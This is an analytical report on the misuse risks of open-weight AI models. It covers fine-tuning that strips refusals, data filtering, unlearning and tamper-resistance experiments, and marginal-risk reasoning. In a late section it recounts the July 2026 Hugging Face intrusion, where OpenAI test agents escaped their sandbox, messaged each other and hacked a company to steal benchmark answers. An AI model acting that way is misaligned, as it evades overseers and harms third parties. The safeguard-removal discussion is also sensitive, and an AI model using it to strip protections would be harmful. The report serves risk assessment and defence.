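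The IWF thinks the open-weight video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in abuse videos. Tencent's and Alibaba's models became available shortly before or during that year, which is consistent with this. But the IWF doesn't publish a breakdown of videos by model, and its analysts also changed how they searched, so the share of the increase that came from Chinese models is unknown.

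Children are reporting fake images of themselves too. A British helpline received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. By the end of June, analysts had confirmed abuse material in 268 of the reports they acted on. A child can't always tell how someone made a fake, and some of the fakes may have involved ordinary photo editing.

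The people making such images are sometimes children. More than 80% of those arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korean schools and universities in 2024 were teenagers, according to the IWF. Even a safeguard that a determined adult could remove might have stopped some of these teenagers.

### Role-play and companion apps

Sexual role-play on text models is common, but it is hard to say how much of it involves open-weight models. *State of AI*, a December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that role-play accounted for about half of the text that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter. Much of that was games and storytelling rather than sex. OpenRouter's users also choose their own models and are probably more technically minded than most companion-app users.

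Open-weight models suit companion apps because the company behind an app can adjust the model's personality, choose what it will discuss and keep using it even if the model's developer later changes its policy. A company that builds on a closed model has to follow the supplier's rules on sexual content. Companion apps rarely disclose which model they use, and there is no reliable count of how many run on DeepSeek, Qwen or another Chinese family.

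In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had tried an AI companion. The figure covers friendly conversation and entertainment as well as romance, and it doesn't distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. It is therefore weak evidence of how many minors have sexual conversations with a Chinese or open-weight model.

A language model can't reliably tell how old its user is. It may pick up clues from the conversation, but a 14-year-old can claim to be 30. An app can check age when someone opens an account, restrict sexual content to adults and look for signs that a user has lied about their age. A company that builds an app on downloaded weights has to add these safeguards itself.

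In 2025, IWF analysts found companion sites that offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate illegal images during the chat. Some members of the public had reached these sites by clicking advertisements on mainstream social media, which took no technical skill. The sites show how a text model and an image model can be combined in one product. IWF doesn't identify the models, so the case can't be counted as evidence against open-weight text models in particular.

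### Hard cases

An adult performer might want to make and sell AI-generated sexual images of herself. She has consented, and making them is generally lawful, but her request may look identical to one from someone who has stolen her photographs. A company can ask for proof of identity and consent, whereas a model running on a private computer cannot check. Refusing all sexual images of real people prevents some harmless uses, but it is easier to defend than trusting the user. Performing in pornography doesn't amount to consent to AI-generated images. Fourteen of the hundred most downloaded models that Hawkins and colleagues examined depicted adult performers, with no sign that they had agreed. If a 17-year-old wants sexual images of themselves, the images would be abuse material regardless of consent.

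It is sometimes unclear whether a person in an image is real. A generator asked for an imaginary woman may produce a face very close to one in its training data. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which software matched generated faces to real ones, but human reviewers disagreed about some of the matches. Existing legal guidance doesn't specify how close a resemblance has to be. This doubt mostly arises when someone finds an image without knowing how it was made. If a user supplies a photograph or names a person, the model's developer or host has much less reason to be unsure.

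A novel about growing up may mention that two sixteen-year-olds slept together without describing it, and a survivor may want help writing about their own abuse. Refusing to help with either would treat a serious subject as if it were pornography. An explicit role-play about someone with a child's body and behaviour is different, even if the user insists that the character is 18. The law also varies. Canada and Australia include some written material in their definitions of child abuse material, while the main English offences concern images. When a story leaves a character's age genuinely unclear, a model can decline to write an explicit scene and still help with the rest, which is usually enough for a legitimate writer.

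The hardest technical question is when a model becomes an abuse tool. A general video model may be able to produce abuse material although its developer never wanted that. Someone may then adapt it using images of abuse, with the clear purpose of making more. The new English offence covers generators made with the intention of producing abuse material, so it covers the adapted model but not every general model that could produce the same output. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions that show how courts will judge intention when there is little evidence beyond the model itself.

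Two proposed questions are how readily a model produces child sexual abuse material compared with other content, and how much an adaptation adds to what the original model could already do. Both are sensible, but answering them directly could involve creating illegal images. An offender can also combine a general model with an add-on that reproduces a particular person's face to make sexual images of a real child. Neither file is an abuse generator by itself, so investigators who examine them separately might find nothing illegal.

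## Safeguards built into the weights

The only safeguards left in a private copy of a model are those built into the model itself. They limit either its willingness to answer or its knowledge. Limits on knowledge generally last longer, because a person can restore willingness with only examples of a model complying, while restoring missing knowledge requires the knowledge itself, which can be scarce and hard to check.

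Safeguards can also weaken a model's useful abilities. Removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less helpful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers, and a developer that removes too much may lose users to one that removes less.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of abilities that stay intact. Further training can remove refusals by undoing only the wrapper.

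Researchers usually measure this kind of resistance in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reports that a few steps are enough to remove ordinary refusals. The model loses little else. For example, OpenAI found that its altered copy of gpt-oss refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

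Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own discharge letters to teach it the house style. The model may then refuse fewer harmful requests, even though none of the letters concerns weapons or hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with GLM's developer Z.ai, warns that commonly used, harmless datasets have had this effect. A likely reason is that the new examples all show the model following instructions, and none of them rewards it for keeping its old refusals.

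The hospital might then share its model with other hospitals, or a company that had fine-tuned a model in the same way might build a public service on it. Neither would know that the safeguard had weakened unless it repeated the refusal tests after fine-tuning.

### Copies with the refusals removed

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves, because others have already published thousands of such models. Casper and colleagues also cite research that found open-weight models that had been fine-tuned for particular malicious tasks, which goes further than removing refusals.

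The number of modified copies is a poor measure of harm because it doesn't indicate how many people use them or for what purpose. Many users probably want violent fiction, frank medical answers or security work that the original model declined.

Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the risk from the largest open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise. Ordinary people will mostly be limited to modified copies of smaller models. This limit matters less as small models improve, and it disappears if a host offers a large modified model as a service.

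### The gap widens as models grow

A model's refusal rate can stay the same from one generation to the next while the danger from removing its safeguards increases. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for the research organisation FAR.AI by comparing models with their safeguards intact to copies with the safeguards removed. They called the difference in dangerous ability the safety gap.

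Their measure multiplies a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking by the share of openly harmful requests it complies with. The test questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The harmful requests come from a separate set of 1,111 about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A high score requires both knowledge of the subject and compliance with harmful requests.

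A larger model can show a wider gap between its scores with and without refusals, even when its refusal training is equally good. For example, if a small model gets 40% of the knowledge questions right, a large one gets 80%, and both comply with 5% of harmful requests, they score 2% and 4%. If both comply with 95% once their refusals are removed, they score 38% and 76%. The gap is then 36 points for the small model and 72 for the large one.

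These figures are invented, but Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. The safety gap grew with model size in both families they tested, Meta's Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (half a billion to 72 billion).

The measure is rough. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and answering a multiple-choice question takes much less ability than guiding a project. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model complies as often on subjects where its answers are accurate as on those where they are poor. The models also date from 2024. But the direction of the result is hard to avoid as long as refusals are easy to remove, because anyone who removes them gets whatever ability the developer has added since the last release.

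A developer that tests only the guarded version would see the score rise from 2% to 4% in the example and might reasonably think little had changed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Alibaba had tested Qwen-2.5 this way. The company's technical report gave low compliance rates for requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, but Alibaba had apparently not tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

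### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than train it to withhold that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, is the most detailed public experiment with this approach. The researchers trained several models from scratch, varying only how much text on dual-use biology (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications) was in the training data.

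The screening had to use little compute, because a training set contains hundreds of millions of documents. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on sensitive biology. A simple program then checked every training document against the list, using almost no compute. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further screening.

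A word list can't distinguish a virology paper from a news story about a flu outbreak, so the researchers added another stage for the documents it flagged. They trained a small language model on nearly 200,000 labelled examples to separate sensitive biology from ordinary biology and everything else. This classifier estimated how likely each flagged document was to be sensitive, and the researchers removed those above a set threshold. The classifier used computing equal to an estimated 0.83% of that needed to train the model, and the whole screening took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

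The researchers mostly preferred to remove too much. For the bulk of the training, they removed every document the word list caught, 8.42% of the total, from the data for both of their main filtered models. In the final phase, where the text is more specialised, they did the same for one model, removing 9.36%, but used the classifier for the other and removed only 4.96%.

The answers to the standard test of what the models still knew are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, when chance would be 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

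The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading. They also kept their knowledge of high-school and college biology. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of that comparison because those subjects overlap heavily with what the filter removed. This makes sense for checking whether the filter damaged unrelated abilities, but a virologist would probably find a filtered model much less useful, and the experiment doesn't show by how much.

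To test resistance to tampering, the researchers trained the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which all act after pre-training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless text from Wikipedia did not restore the missing knowledge. The same training quickly defeated a leading method of suppressing knowledge after pre-training.

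The safeguard failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. The models lacked particular facts but could still read and reason, so an AI agent that can search the web could make up for much of what the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the uplift in such cases is limited, since a person who can find the document could read it without the model. This is convincing when the person needs a simple fact, but less so when they need help understanding or applying the document.

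The experiment also doesn't show whether filtering would work as well in a leading model. The test models had 6.9 billion weights, did worse than other open models of similar size and worked only with text. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might learn more from the few that the filter misses. Casper and colleagues add that models can sometimes infer things that no single training document states. Filtering is also harder when the text is in many languages, which matters for Chinese developers because an English word list would miss a Chinese paper. A developer may find out that a filter has failed only after a long training run, and would then have to start again.

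#### The gpt-oss filter

In one of the few results from a large released model, OpenAI's researchers found an implementation of data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues. The reason for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is hard to identify because developers rarely publish how much data they filtered out or how they chose what to remove. The filter may have been too narrow. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science has a more lasting effect than removing a niche topic within it. OpenAI also let its altered model browse the web, the situation in which filtering failed in the smaller experiment.

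#### Filtering doesn't remove willingness

Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for changing its behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data, then gave their models ordinary safety training. Some of these models were easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to tampering.

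They suspect the difference depends on how much specialist knowledge each kind of harm requires. A detailed fact about a virus appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Insulting someone or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the behaviour from almost any text. A model may even need harmful material in its training data to recognise it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results from both kinds of filtering.

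### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering skills

Hacking falls somewhere between a body of facts and a general skill, and Moonshot has published an unusually clear measurement of how filtering training data affects a model's ability to do it. When the company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

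Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this improvement to two sources: security material in the general text used midway through training, and a set of security tasks the model practised in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

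The comparison used Moonshot's own test, built on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
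| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the new model would have scored about 57 points higher than its predecessor. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. The rest apparently came from better programming and longer training in general, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

The effect may be somewhat larger than it looks. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and allowing three attempts hides some of the difference. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the scores would correspond to a success rate of about 54% per attempt without the cuts and 43% with them. An attacker who gets only one try would notice the difference. But even 43% would be a high success rate against real software, and UK AISI found the released model about equal to Claude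 Mythos 5 on its new simulated networks.

That result is roughly what Moonshot was aiming for. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and Mythos 5 was about five months old when Moonshot published the weights. However, this standard allows a more capable open release each time the closed models improve. It limits how far an open model can get ahead of the others, but sets no fixed limit on the model's capabilities.

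Filtering may still be able to reduce hacking ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", which suggests that it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the start of training. Nobody knows how capable a large model would be at hacking if its developer had kept security material out from the start.

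There are still good reasons to expect less from filtering here than in biology. Finding a flaw mostly requires reading code closely and working out what could go wrong, which a good programmer also has to do. Moonshot's test also gives the model the source code, which contains most of the information it needs, much as the open-book biology test gave the filtered models the abstract. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the open questions for filtering because the harmful skill is so closely tied to defensive work.

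The loss of useful ability is also more direct. People who fix software lose the same 9.5 points as people who attack it, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check old programs that rarely get a security review. A deeper cut could make matters worse, because a model that had never read about common security flaws would probably write more of them into its own code.

It is also unclear how long the reduction would survive tampering, since Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as trained. Security exercises and accounts of old flaws are easy to find online, so someone who wanted to teach the model the missing skills would have much less trouble gathering material than an attacker interested in biology. Someone seeking those skills might instead download DeepSeek's model, which scores higher by Moonshot's own figures.

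### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers have to filter training data before they train a model. Removing knowledge from a model that is already trained would require a different method, and researchers have proposed many, called unlearning methods. Typically, the developer trains the model further to do badly on a chosen subject, while using other examples to preserve the rest of its abilities.

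One of the strongest unlearning methods, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing whenever a chosen subject comes up. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it seemed to work about as well as filtering as long as nobody changed the weights. It did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. Unlike filtering, it could also stop the model from using dangerous information that a user had supplied. But circuit breaking soon failed under further training, while filtering did not, probably because unlearning, like refusal training, hides knowledge more than it removes it.

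In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the model so that its safeguards still hold afterward. Tamirisa and colleagues developed a well-known version called TAR. They reported in 2024 that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and that the model kept its harmless abilities.

Outside tests have been much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. Those teams also found that it made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities, and that these side effects were worse than its developers had reported. *TamperBench* (2026) ran a range of defences through the same tests and found that those applied after pre-training were "largely unsuccessful under systematic stress testing".

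A safeguard can resist every attack its developers chose to test and still fail against a slightly different one. Dombrowski and colleagues note that small changes in how an attacker runs the training have defeated safeguards meant to resist tampering. A safeguard should therefore be judged by its worst result. *TamperBench* adds that researchers use different attacks and measures, which makes their claims hard to compare.

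Models with both filtering and circuit breaking held up best across the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried. But none of their models withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the missing information.

### What a number of steps means in time and money

Several hundred steps take little time to run. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At that speed, 300 steps take half an hour. If renting one such chip costs $4 an hour, the 300 steps cost about $4 and the full 10,000 about $140.

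These sums apply to a small model. Each step costs more on a larger one, and training a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes many chips working together. Step counts from different experiments aren't equivalent, because a step can involve more or less text. Even so, a safeguard that lasts a few hundred steps adds little to the cost of an attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run many more. They apply the same reasoning to their own result of 10,000 steps, which they say isn't very much in absolute terms.

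Filtering mostly makes misuse harder by forcing attackers to find material to train on, which someone who only wants to remove refusals doesn't need. The biology documents in the experiment came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and even these were fairly harmless stand-ins. An attacker would need accurate material on actual weapons and enough expertise to recognise mistakes in it. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be the main obstacle, although nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

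Casper and colleagues say that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make removing them too burdensome for most people.

### False beliefs and missing parts

O'Brien and colleagues also tried planting false information. They had a language model add errors to the sensitive biology documents, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed the results into the training data. They expected a model with wrong beliefs to be harder to correct than one with none. The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real material, but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at guessing. Anthropic had earlier planted false beliefs successfully on a smaller scale, so a more careful attempt might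 work. But honest users would then get confident wrong answers instead of a refusal.

A developer could also hold back part of the model and run that part on its own servers. The developer would keep some control over use, but users could no longer run the whole model privately, which is the main attraction of open weights. Casper and colleagues discuss partial access mainly as a stage before full release.

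### Which safeguards suit which harms

The evidence is strongest for biology and thin for most other subjects. The table's entries on biology and hacking are based on the experiments above, and most of the others are inferred from the kind of knowledge or skill involved.

| Harm | Refusal training | Filtering the training data | Unlearning and tamper-resistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Stops casual requests, but a few training steps can remove it | The most durable option so far; fails when the user supplies the information | Lasts several hundred steps at most; can add to filtering |
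| Chemical weapons | As for biology | Promising, because the knowledge is specialised, but *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology | Probably the same limits as for biology |
| Explosives | As for biology | Probably weak, because the information is easy to find and supply | Probably weak for the same reason |
| Hacking | Misses requests that don't reveal their purpose | Small effect in Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Moonshot filtered late in training | Hard to use without harming programming and defensive work |
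| Fraud and scam messages | Misses requests that look like ordinary business writing | Unsuitable, because the skill is ordinary writing | Unsuitable for the same reason |
| Sexual text | Easy to remove, and modified copies are common | Probably weak, because willingness matters more than knowledge | Little evidence |
| Sexual images of real people, and child sexual abuse material | Most downloadable image and video generators have none | Limits the original model, but add-on files can restore sexual output | Would have to survive add-on files; little evidence that any method does |

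## How much harm an open release adds

Someone with enough skill and material can eventually defeat any safeguard in a model's weights. Whether a developer should publish a very capable model therefore depends largely on what people could do with an unguarded copy. The argument against publishing has five premises:

1. The developer cannot reverse a release.
2. People who have the weights can remove the model's refusals.
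3. What the model can do without refusals is dangerous.
4. Attackers have no equally good alternative.
5. Society cannot adapt before attackers make use of the model.

Developers can't recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can remove its refusals, whether the model is weak or strong. These facts alone therefore don't show that a particular release is a mistake. That also depends on the model and the kind of harm.

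### Irreversible releases and removable refusals

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Tse and colleagues add that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This gives developers who are unsure about a model a reason to wait.

However, waiting to release a model also delays any good it would do, and the danger from a release can fade even though the release is permanent. Copies of open-weight language models from 2023 still exist, but they add little to what an attacker can do because much better models are now available. Sexual images are an exception, because people can still use an image generator from 2022 to humiliate someone today.

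The evidence that people can remove refusals from open-weight models is overwhelming. The best objection to the claim that open release adds harm is that closed models have a similar weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of its closed GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. People jailbreak closed models too. In June 2026 the Trump administration received reports of a jailbreak that got past the hacking safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and it used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

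The Fable case supports both sides of the debate over open release. A leading company's safeguards had apparently failed, so closed weights did not guarantee safety. But the government could still restrict access to the model, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded the weights.

### Whether the remaining capability is dangerous

The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking, where the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. The evidence is less clear for biology, and developers' own tests may be unable to settle the question. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

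Failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a rule requiring proof of safety would block every capable model, while one requiring proof of danger would allow some dangerous models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether supporters of a release must prove that the model is safe or opponents must prove that it is dangerous.

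Özcan and colleagues put the burden on developers. They argue that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far should not reassure anyone, because models are improving quickly. The record is still somewhat reassuring, since millions of people have had access to open-weight models for years. But most of that experience is with models much weaker than those of late 2026, and misuse of a private copy is hard to detect.

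### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and publications already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the idea central to the debate. By January 2025, Bengio and colleagues could describe a high-level consensus that people should judge openness this way. As a formula:

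marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating how much harm an open release adds to the baseline. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes how much of the harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. The warnings in those six studies could still have been right, but the studies had not shown that open models added to the harm.

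The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that a new open-weight model would give a certain kind of attacker an 8% chance of success. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Chance of success without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 6 points |
| An older open-weight model | 5% | 3 points |
| A jailbroken closed model | 7% | 1 point |

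For the same model and attacker, an opponent of the release could say that it quadruples the attacker's chances of success, while a supporter could say that it barely changes them.

The harm an open release adds should be measured against what attackers would use if the developer kept the weights private. Older open-weight models will remain available either way, so web search alone is too low a baseline for judging one more release, though it is the right baseline for measuring how much harm open-weight models have added in total.

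A jailbroken closed model is harder to account for because the attacker may lose access to it. Suppose the company bans half of these attackers before they finish, and the banned ones fall back on the older open-weight model. The attackers' average chance of success without the new release is then 6%, halfway between 7% with the jailbroken model and 5% with the older one, so the release adds two percentage points instead of one. The result depends heavily on how well the company monitors its service, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed service is safe.

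DeepSeek's December 2026 policy uses two of these baselines. ChinaTechNews reports that the company will compare each release candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two harms themselves, and judged the marginal risk of one of them, non-consensual sexual images, to be considerable. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but a customised open model made it much easier for someone without skill to target a particular person. Researchers have since found tens of thousands of such models, which supports that judgment.

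Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a low marginal risk when used to find software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, and the researchers knew of no successful attempt to use an open model this way. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. This assessment was reasonable in February 2024 but is no longer reliable, because the open-weight models of 2026 can build exploits and take over simulated networks.

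Marginal risk is hard to estimate even with an agreed baseline, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had chosen differently. Kapoor and colleagues also say their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of, so it can't settle a release decision by itself.

### Whether society can adapt in time

Defenders have a few months after a capability appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious users.

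Zhang argues that attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in, whereas defenders have to guard every one. He cites a survey in which experts leaned towards the same view, at least for the short term. Kapoor and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that defenders know their own systems and can watch them constantly, so a tool that analyses activity at machine speed may help them more than it helps attackers.

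How much time society needs depends on the harm. A software company may fix a flaw within days of learning of it, although its customers can take months to install the update. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of the defences that Tse and colleagues mention, requires cooperation from many suppliers and perhaps new laws. A delay of four to seven months could make a real difference to fixing software flaws but is probably too short to put DNA screening in place. Tse and colleagues therefore treat society's resilience as part of the risk, so whether a given model is safe to publish might change from year to year.

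### What people gain from open weights

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can examine a model's internals, change it and repeat each other's experiments, whereas a company can alter or retire a closed model halfway through a study. Much of what the public knows about how easily refusals can be removed, and how well filtering training data resists tampering, comes from experiments that required the weights.

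Open-weight models also have practical benefits. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. A small developer can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. AISI adds that users can depend on an open-weight model because no provider can change or withdraw it. Open-weight models are also cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, though attackers save as much as defenders.

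Open weights also spread power. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Most countries can't train a leading model, but many could run and adapt one that somebody else trained. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a few companies should not be the ones to decide what behaviour is acceptable in a technology that so many people use.

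Nobody has measured these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software. Some of the benefits, such as tracing the source of a model's bias, require the training data as well as the weights.

Gomes goes further, arguing that restrictions can make misuse worse by pushing people towards services with less oversight. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips past American export controls. He also cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but neither involves someone who wanted to misuse an open-weight model, so they are weak evidence that withholding weights would increase harm.

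### The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The most prominent example of defenders benefiting from open weights began with a test of closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters to see their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

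The agents in the test were not supposed to have internet access, but they exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems and got online. They also began leaving each other messages, although OpenAI had not set them up to work together. An internal team had noticed signs of both in late May. The staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed.

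Many agents were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had solved. They worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers and tried to steal them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents took over a program running on another company's service and used it as a base to break into Hugging Face's internal systems. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

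An independent investigation by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the intrusion did not improve their scores. Most of them already had the correct answer and treated the test as requiring more.

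Hugging Face knew none of this at the time. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the log, which referred to stolen credentials, never left the company.

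Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the company's own network on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or an account that might get flagged. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it was more cautious in its written account than either man, and said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

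The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defenders, and that a capable private model is useful in an emergency. Some commentators claimed more. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) overstates in its headline what GLM-5.2 did, since Hugging Face credits the model only with analysing the attack. It also mattered little that the model was Chinese, because Hugging Face could have used any sufficiently capable model that it could run itself and that didn't refuse to read the log.

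A closed provider can reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI (2026) says it has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users more access to its models' hacking abilities. That would help with refusals in a future attack, but Hugging Face would still have to send its logs to OpenAI.

The intrusion came from a closed research model whose weights OpenAI fully controlled, so keeping weights private isn't enough to prevent harm. But OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the model afterwards. If the weights had been public, anyone with a copy could have kept running it. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

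### Who can misuse a very large model

Tse and colleagues divide potential users of an open-weight model into four kinds. The middle column of the table summarises their descriptions, and the right-hand column applies them to a model with a trillion or more weights.

| Kind of user | What they can do with open weights | With a very large model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Runs ready-made software and tries published jailbreaks, but doesn't change the weights | Has to use a host or settle for a smaller model |
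| Skilled developer | Fine-tunes and edits models on a single machine with public tools | Would struggle to retrain the whole model |
| Professional team | Fine-tunes whole models and builds agents around them | Can probably run and modify it on rented machines |
| Well-resourced actor | Has expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's | Can run it at full capacity and train it to do more |

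The groups best able to use a very large model don't necessarily gain the most from its open release. A well-resourced government may already have good models and its own hackers and scientists. The largest marginal risk may come from professional teams, such as an organised criminal group that could afford to run a leading model but couldn't have trained one.

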